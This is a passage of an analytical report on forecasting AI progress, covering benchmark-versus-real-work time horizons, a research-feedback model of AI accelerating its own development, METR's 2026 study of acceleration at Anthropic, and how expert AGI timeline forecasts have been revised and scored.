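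A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast date by about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at different levels, which is some reason to expect the gap to stay constant. Whether the gap is growing, as Naam claims, is therefore more important than its current size.

OpenAI's own figures support him only in part. The estimated success rates on research tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* roughly doubled between March and October. The last two rows of the table show the horizons implied by those rates, calculated by drawing a logistic curve through each month's two success rates, with each group of tasks placed at the geometric midpoint of its range.

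| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend. The implied 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, as one would expect from Naam's argument. These conversions are rough, because each curve has only two points and three of the four horizons are shorter than any task in the two groups. The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since his figure includes an upward adjustment.

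Impossible tasks could explain some of the difference between the two rows. If 15% of the tasks that researchers assign are impossible, an AI system has to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon would then stay short even as it improved greatly on the tasks it could do. Naam says his conclusions hold after adjusting for this. The 80% figure is closer to the reliability a company needs to leave an AI system unsupervised, so the slow growth still matters for economic forecasts.

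The mix of tasks in the data can also change. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were writing serving code, the average would be 52%. If writing serving code rose to three-quarters of tasks, the average would fall to 38.5% even though the AI systems were no worse. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), researchers have been giving AI systems longer and more complex tasks. OpenAI's figures understate progress if tasks also became harder within each length group, and overstate it if researchers learned to assign the tasks that AI handles well.

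METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The finding covers well-specified tasks, as Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it is compatible with slower progress on messy work and does not contradict Naam.

The real-work series are too short to show whether the gap is growing. Google has published figures for only one period. OpenAI's latest series runs from March to October, and OpenAI changed its method after its first report in September. If AI followed the pattern in other technologies' cost records, yearly shocks would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 doublings, and shocks over seven months about 1.1. The implied 50% horizon grew by 1.4 doublings in that time, so the 95% range for the underlying growth would include both zero and rates much faster than METR's trend.

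On the same assumption, OpenAI would need about a year and a half of consistent data to rule out zero growth. It would need more than 20 years to distinguish the apparent 2.4 doublings a year in its data from a benchmark pace of three. It would need less time if benchmarks and real work shared most of their shocks, because an analyst could then track the gap between them directly. For that, OpenAI would have to keep its method fixed and report results for the same kinds of task each month.

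## Causal models and evidence of AI speeding up its own development

A forecaster who doubts that the growth rate will last can model what drives it. AI developers build better systems by using more computing power and finding better methods. People still direct the search, but AI systems now help, so each improvement in AI can bring the next one sooner. A trend fitted to years in which AI gave little help reflects almost none of this effect.

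### The research-feedback equation

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts Jones's equation for economic growth to AI research. It replaces the stock of knowledge with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when better methods halve the training compute needed to reach a given capability. The compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by this measure A grew about 2.5-fold a year.

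A simple version of their model is

growth rate of A = δ·R^λ / A^β.

R is research effort, which includes researchers, computing power for their experiments and any AI systems that do research. The exponent λ sets how strongly the pace of progress responds to effort, β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and δ is a constant. If research effort stays fixed, growth slows as A rises.

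AI adds a loop, because better methods produce a more capable model, which then adds to research effort. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises capability by b%, and that a 1% rise in capability raises research effort by a%. While the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed, R is then proportional to A^(a·b), and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ·a·b − β).

Growth speeds up as A rises if the exponent is positive, stays constant if it is zero and fades if it is negative. Dividing by β gives the strength of the feedback,

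F = (λ/β)·a·b,

and growth accelerates when F is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no additional people or computing power.

For example, let λ and β both equal 1, so that each doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. The first doubling takes 12 months. The length of the next one depends on how much research effort the better AI systems add.

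| Research effort after each doubling of A | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as large | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| 2 times as large | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2.5 times as large | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Some shortage would prevent this, so the row applies only while the exponents stay the same.

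Feedback below the threshold can still make progress much faster when companies keep hiring people and buying computing power for research. If those outside inputs grow at a steady rate and training compute stays fixed, feedback eventually multiplies the growth rate of A by 1/(1 − F). With F at 0.5, the growth rate doubles and stays there. So even if a company finds that it is improving its models twice as fast as before, it has not shown that the process can sustain itself.

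### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three parts of F separately. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Studies suggest that both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. To estimate b, they use the ECI, which rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, and assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. For growth to sustain itself, research effort would then have to double with every 4.5-point rise, or grow by about 15% per point.

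Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort a point adds, so they make a rough calculation. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its programming tool Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is close to the first row of the table above. They conclude that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but add that the gain per point has been rising and may pass the threshold soon.

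Another estimate in their paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would raise λ/β to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7% per point, which the observed 9% would exceed. But the tenfold figure fits the rest of the model poorly. Combined with training compute that grows about 4.5-fold a year, it implies an ECI rise of 25 points a year. The threefold figure implies 17, much closer to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI measured.

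The 9% is probably too high because it relies on self-reported productivity. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Respondents thought they worked three times as fast, which suggests much of the extra speed went into less valuable tasks. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. The effect on total research effort is smaller still, since researchers also need computing power for experiments.

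Records of completed work avoid this problem but raise others. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated from this that AI programming tools had more than doubled each researcher's total output. He assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as it was before 2025. If AI systems write longer programs for the same job, the gain is smaller. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

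### Why acceleration might stop

The exponents in the equation can change as AI improves. Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two processes, and AI can improve only the second. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 units, and making it a hundred times as efficient cuts it to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double, however much the second process improves. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A forecaster who mistook it for a lasting acceleration and extended the trend would greatly overestimate later progress.

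Shortages of people, computing power or data could have the same effect. A shortage of human judgement about which ideas to pursue might also do so, though AI is improving here too. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about AI research with those of its models. Models released in 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

Research could also speed up without much effect on the economy if AI improves mainly at tasks whose results a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. If acceleration is narrow, moving the forecast for an automated coder earlier would justify a much smaller change in the forecasts for general AI or faster economic growth.

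### A dated forecast and its critics

The forecasting group AI Futures uses a causal model to predict dates. Its earlier model supported *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One version of that model extrapolated METR's time horizon by assuming that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

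titotal criticised this model in 2025, arguing that its accelerating curve had little empirical or theoretical support and fitted past data poorly. With such a curve, the starting horizon also has surprisingly little influence on the date. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of about one working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Each doubling takes | Starting from one hour | Starting from one second |
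|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 31 months | 41 months |
| The same time | 50 months | 104 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 83 months | 358 months |

In the first row, AI systems that could do almost nothing would need only ten months longer than systems with a one-hour horizon. The answer therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve and little on the measured horizon.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the technical criticisms and revised the model, but still defended accelerating growth as plausible. An AI system that can do any task a person can do has no finite horizon, so the horizon must at some point grow faster than a constant doubling time allows. This is a good reason to expect growth to accelerate eventually, but it does not show that the acceleration has begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

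The AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier model in December 2025, is closer to the research-feedback equation. Its inputs include the computing power and people that companies devote to research. It converts progress in training into a time horizon, estimates how much coding AI can automate, and feeds the automated work back into research. It then models "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one did, mainly because it projected less help from AI before that point.

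Historical data constrain the growth of computing power and the recent growth of the time horizon, but modellers have to set several other parameters by judgement. These include the time horizon a system needs to count as an automated coder, the speed at which research taste improves, and how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon become easier or harder. The last of these can move the forecast date by two decades. Building a causal model makes these assumptions explicit without adding evidence for them.

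Evidence from 2026 on AI Futures' expectations is mixed. Zvi calculates that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice, and notes that AI Futures' recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon. Both findings can be right, because AI may help researchers a great deal with short tasks but fail at long ones.

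### If computing power grows more slowly

Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so trends fitted to that period don't show what would happen if it grew more slowly. The ECI figures allow a rough estimate. The index rises by 17 points a year when compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. If compute grew only 2.1-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the index would rise by roughly 12 points a year. If algorithmic progress also halved, it would rise by 8.5. The forecast therefore depends on whether better algorithms require more compute.

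*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) argues that algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing power, because researchers need it for their experiments. Its model also uses the observation that training compute and METR's time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Together, these imply that the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Applied to OpenAI's projected computing power, the model in one case predicts a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extrapolation does. The model assumes there is no self-sustaining acceleration, so it represents one side of the disagreement. Its premise of constant growth also conflicts with the evidence for a faster pace since 2024.

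Some methods may also work only on a large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which

capability = min(A, T)·T,

where T is training compute. With A and T both at 10, capability is 100. If T stays at 10, capability stays at 100 even when A rises to 1,000. The estimates they cite put algorithmic progress at 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest, so the real relation may lie somewhere between this case and full independence. But researchers may have found methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. With less computing power, they might have looked for different methods.

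Electricity, money and public opposition could all slow the growth of compute. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and cancellations over three years totalled $85 billion. A trend line fitted to the years before this opposition reflects only limits that companies had already overcome.

OpenAI's pauses in training its latest models in August and September 2026 changed the inputs in another way. If nobody makes up for the lost time, a pause delays every later milestone by up to the length of the pause without changing the growth rate. Stopping all work for one month each year would reduce average progress by about 8%. The reduction would be smaller if researchers kept working on methods during the pause. A lasting agreement to develop AI more slowly would be a structural break.

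The size of either effect depends on decisions that have few precedents. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in improving AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Forecasters can be clearer by estimating progress without a slowdown and giving the probability of a slowdown separately, rather than combining both in one trend.

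### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR studied the feedback loop from inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The work involved the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November.

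The main result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress on well-specified tasks was around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow if METR picked October 2025 because the scores seemed to bend there. However, Anthropic had already calculated a ratio of 1.86 in April, using a break at Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, though that result depended mostly on one model. METR included several later models and obtained almost the same ratio, so its result is a partial test of the break Anthropic had proposed.

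Other choices in the analysis change the result more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two explanations for the lower figure are that earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the apparent acceleration comes from an error in the baseline.

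Growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow, as METR warned. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the measured one, the ratio drops from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it consists of tasks that are easy to check. Naam could not extend his comparison of benchmarks with real work to Anthropic, which had published less detailed data than OpenAI and Google.

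The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, three of which finished training between July and October. Zvi notes that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace, but that this reading is hard to maintain once the internal models are included. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, to 1.9. They could also bias the comparison, because companies finish training a model before they release it. If METR dated recent models by the end of training and older ones by release, a three-month difference over one year would by itself make progress look 25% faster.

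A larger jump with a smaller change in slope is also possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the scores quite well. The jump would be a one-off gain, perhaps from a larger family of models, and forecasters should not expect one every year.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which weakens Todd's suggestion from the spring that an unusually large increase in compute might explain it. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, for capabilities to improve 1.9 times as fast with no change in compute growth, algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast. Data and computing power for experiments could account for part of that speed-up.

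METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. If this means 80% of the increase in pace, then without AI's help Anthropic would have improved its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR called the guess very uncertain and thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI systems would soon contribute more on their own.

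In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speed does not carry over to the whole company. Even taken literally, the estimates don't show that the feedback sustains itself. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, that happens only if research effort doubles every 4.5 ECI points. Anthropic's index has been rising by 29 points a year. If its points are comparable to Epoch AI's, research effort would have to double every eight weeks at that rate.

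Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that explaining what drove the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but readers still have to rely on METR's word much more for the cause of the speed-up than for the benchmark trend.

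METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the details.

The main rival explanation is that Anthropic adopted a successful method later than OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running comment thread, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled only in late 2025. Both companies' trends look fairly straight before and after their breaks. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because AI systems were too weak at the time. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning might therefore explain both breaks.

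This account fits the public record well, and METR's view that other factors mattered more in late 2025 partly supports it. It explains less well why METR, which had access to internal evidence, attributed most of the later acceleration to AI. If the cause was a late change of method, Anthropic's progress would follow a steeper but constant slope, and companies that already used the method would not speed up again. If the cause is growing help from AI, the slope should keep rising at Anthropic and eventually rise elsewhere. One year of noisy scores after the break is too little to tell these patterns apart.

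### Anthropic's own assessments

METR had already disputed Anthropic's interpretation of such evidence in its review of the company's February risk report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, that Anthropic gave too much weight to a small staff survey, and that Anthropic had overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. By August, the two disagreed about the pace itself. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already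 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. According to Zvi, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that month estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is compatible with METR's result, which has an interval starting at 1.5 and gives slightly less than an even chance that the true ratio is above 2. METR also had scores from newer models. Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless read the November study as showing that Anthropic had probably crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Whether a company has passed such a threshold can therefore depend on a difference that its benchmark data are too noisy to resolve.

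McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Another benchmark slope would add little to what METR has reported. The research-feedback equation requires growth rates for algorithmic efficiency and for each research input. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish both, along with the share of technical advances that AI produces. The unpublished figures could be large. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If a company's progress speeds up while an input grows that fast, the extra spending may explain part of the gain, and the faster pace may not last when spending growth slows.

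## The record of expert forecasts

The causal models depend on numbers that forecasters set by judgement, and past forecasts are the best evidence of how good that judgement is. Some of those forecasts can already be scored against what happened, and forecasters' revisions to the rest are also informative.

### What a run of revisions can show

A forecaster who uses her information well doesn't expect her forecast to rise or fall on average. Suppose she gives AI a 40% chance of passing some threshold by 2035, but thinks that a year from now she is 75% likely to say 60% and 25% likely to say 20%. Weighted by their probabilities, those future forecasts average 50%, so she should say 50% today. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* applies this rule. Its author had a hunch about how forecasters would soon revise their estimates, and took it as a reason to revise at once.

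If forecasters keep revising their dates in the same direction, they may have the wrong model of AI progress. Someone who assumes a constant growth rate when the rate is rising will find AI ahead of her forecast every year and have to move her date earlier.

The rule holds exactly for probabilities and average dates, but most published timelines give a median date. Suppose that AI has the same chance of arriving each year and that the median is 30 years away. Each year without an arrival makes the median date a year later. The 2% chance that AI arrives that year, which would bring the date forward by decades, offsets this delay. Median dates should therefore tend to become later as long as AI hasn't arrived, which makes repeated moves to earlier dates more striking.

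Even so, one run of revisions is weak evidence. Three revisions in a row go the same way a quarter of the time by chance alone. A good forecaster can also revise in one direction for years if the truth lies at one end of her range. For example, if she thinks fast and slow progress are equally likely and progress turns out to be fast, most news will move her dates earlier, even though her original odds were reasonable.

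Adding more forecasters helps little, because they all watch the same AI systems and read each other's work. If the revisions of 100 forecasters have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average carries about as much information as two independent forecasters.

### Dates from crowds and panels

The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the advocacy website If Anyone Builds It, reports that the median Metaculus date for the first "truly general AI" fell from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Metaculus's own list of questions gave October 2032 on 26 July 2026. The date therefore moved 16 years earlier between 2021 and 2023, but was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, which is what one would expect if progress since 2023 had been roughly on schedule.

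The wording of a question can change a forecast as much as several years of news. In June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects forecasts from Metaculus and a similar site called Manifold, gave a 49% chance of general AI before 2030 and 57% before 2031. That puts the median in 2030, more than two years before the date on Metaculus's list. The same page gave a 27% chance of general AI before 2028 but a 30% chance of general AI that can do any one-hour computer task by the end of 2026. These forecasts can't both be right if "general AI" means the same thing in each.

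*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports how forecasts changed between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys of published AI researchers. The forecast date for a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. For the full automation of labour, which Sarma and colleagues say also requires economic deployment, the date moved from 2164 to 2116, still 69 years later than the 2023 date for outperforming people at every task. Framing the same target differently can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, so surveys can be compared only on questions with the same wording.

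A survey's forecast date can also shift between rounds because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by questioning the same panel repeatedly. In 2025 and again in 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.2 points among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters. Most individual ratings changed by a point or less, while 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than that.

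The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047.

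The 2050 date excludes the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including it lowers the chance of agreement by 2050 to 40% and moves the date when that chance reaches 50% to around 2057. These figures are rough because they combine medians from different questions. Forecasters were also predicting what a panel will conclude, which may differ from whether the system exists. The Institute had to revise an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, because of an error in how it framed a question of this kind.

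The panel's shorter-term forecasts suggest that many experts expected a sudden slowdown. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling every seven months, but only 8 hours by 2030. That implies a doubling time of about two and a half years or more from 2027 on. METR had already published a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

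### Two forecasters who changed direction

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project have left unusually full records of their forecasts. The table gives their median dates for general AI, mostly from the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The figures for 2018 and early 2020 are rough conversions from the probabilities Kokotajlo gave for 2040, and the November 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return". The April 2026 dates are based on a reported shift of about a year and a half.

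| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

Two of the forecasters who published *AI 2027* in April 2025 considered 2027 the most likely single year at the time, but both had later medians. Newspapers later compared that most likely year with a new median, so the delay they reported was larger than the change either forecaster had made.

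Both moved later during 2025. Lifland corrected the group's model and lowered his estimate of how much AI was helping researchers. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they moved earlier again because programming systems had improved faster than expected. By August, their dates were slightly earlier still, but from then on the forecasts assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which makes them hard to compare with the earlier ones.

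The largest recent revision followed METR's study of Anthropic. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff (a "superhuman AI researcher") would exist before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected one in 2027 if there was no substantial slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

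Kokotajlo's record contains eleven revisions: four to earlier dates, then four to later ones, then three to earlier ones. If the seven earlier and four later revisions came in random order, they would form three or fewer runs of consecutive revisions in the same direction only 3% of the time. This suggests that he adjusted too slowly, so that the direction of one revision predicted the direction of the next. But three of the later revisions were small steps within six months, and counting them as one raises the probability to 25%. For Lifland, whose record has five revisions to earlier dates, then two to later ones, then three to earlier ones, the probability is about 20%.

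The two records are not independent either. Kokotajlo attributed his move to 2028 mainly to an argument that Lifland was developing with a colleague. Lifland attributed one of his moves partly to spending time with people who expected general AI sooner. Together, their revisions are a reason to suspect slow adjustment but don't establish it.

Zvi makes the same criticism of the November revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he argues that forecasters should have made many of them months earlier because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. His criticism relies partly on hindsight, since METR's report added an outside check on one company's claims. He still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%.

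### Forecasts that have come due

Several early forecasts of AI progress were too low. Lifland wrote in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems did so in July of that year.

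In a larger test, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts for 2025 by 421 people, whom the website AI Digest recruited mostly through social media and its newsletter. The starting values for the first, second and fifth benchmarks include results from OpenAI's o3, which appeared while the survey was being prepared or answered.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
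|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
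| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was barely attainable, since all the models Epoch AI had run had together solved only 87% of the problems. These forecasts were much more accurate than those for MATH and MMLU, perhaps because forecasters had learned to expect fast progress.

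The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They underestimated the companies' revenue by about half and overestimated public concern more than threefold. The revenue error was only partly due to an out-of-date starting figure, because revenue grew about 4.8-fold during the year and many forecasters had assumed two- or threefold growth. They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for cyberattacks, for weapons such as biological ones and for AI autonomy. All three ratings rose, and the forecasters' median probabilities were 60%, 30% and 65% respectively. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, although three questions are too few to assess the forecasters' skill.

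Accuracy over one year also did little to show whose long-range timeline to trust. Half the participants expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they scored about as well as those who expected it later. Some of the disagreement is about how much benchmark scores matter for general AI, and predicting the scores correctly can't settle that.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* described its scenario in enough detail for its authors to grade it. For each prediction, they divide actual progress by predicted progress, so a pace of 50% means AI has advanced half as far as predicted. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

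The result depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging across categories gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. That is a sensible reason, but they chose the method after the results were available and were grading their own work.

Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue rate reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 74.5% by mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%. METR's time horizon grew almost exactly as the original model implied, but at only 66% of the pace shown on the published chart, which contained an error. Progress in how much AI speeds up research looked especially slow, mostly because the forecasters had lowered their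 estimate of the starting value.

In the scenario, the rapid phase begins in early 2027, 21 months after publication. If progress continued at the graded 65% of that pace, the phase would begin after 32 months, around the end of 2027. But in August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may come from dropping old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. In November, they estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. That estimate relies on METR's uncertain judgement about one company.

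### Which way the errors go

Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Some bold predictions for 2025 also failed. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Elon Musk expected AI that year to be smarter than any single person, and another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

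The direction of the error also depends on what people forecast. Naam found that forecasts based on benchmarks were too high for real research tasks. Most revenue forecasts, however, were too low. Forecasters therefore can't correct for past errors by moving every date earlier.

A forecaster can be wrong and still forecast well if outcomes fall within the stated ranges about as often as they should. Some forecasts clearly missed, including one that gave the Olympiad result a probability of 2.3%. In August 2026, even the fastest of the AI Futures forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, which the group now thinks happened. But surprising results attract attention, and a well-calibrated forecaster who makes a hundred predictions at 3% should expect about three of them to come true. Judging the ranges would require a full list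 of forecasts, including those with unsurprising outcomes, and the 2025 survey's medians are not enough for that.

### Forecasts made several years ahead

There is little evidence that AI forecasts made several years ahead were calibrated. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check. If a group's 80% ranges contained the outcome only 60% of the time, researchers would need about 35 independent outcomes to have a good chance of detecting the problem. Five-year forecasts about AI resolve slowly, and one change, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can affect many of their outcomes at once.

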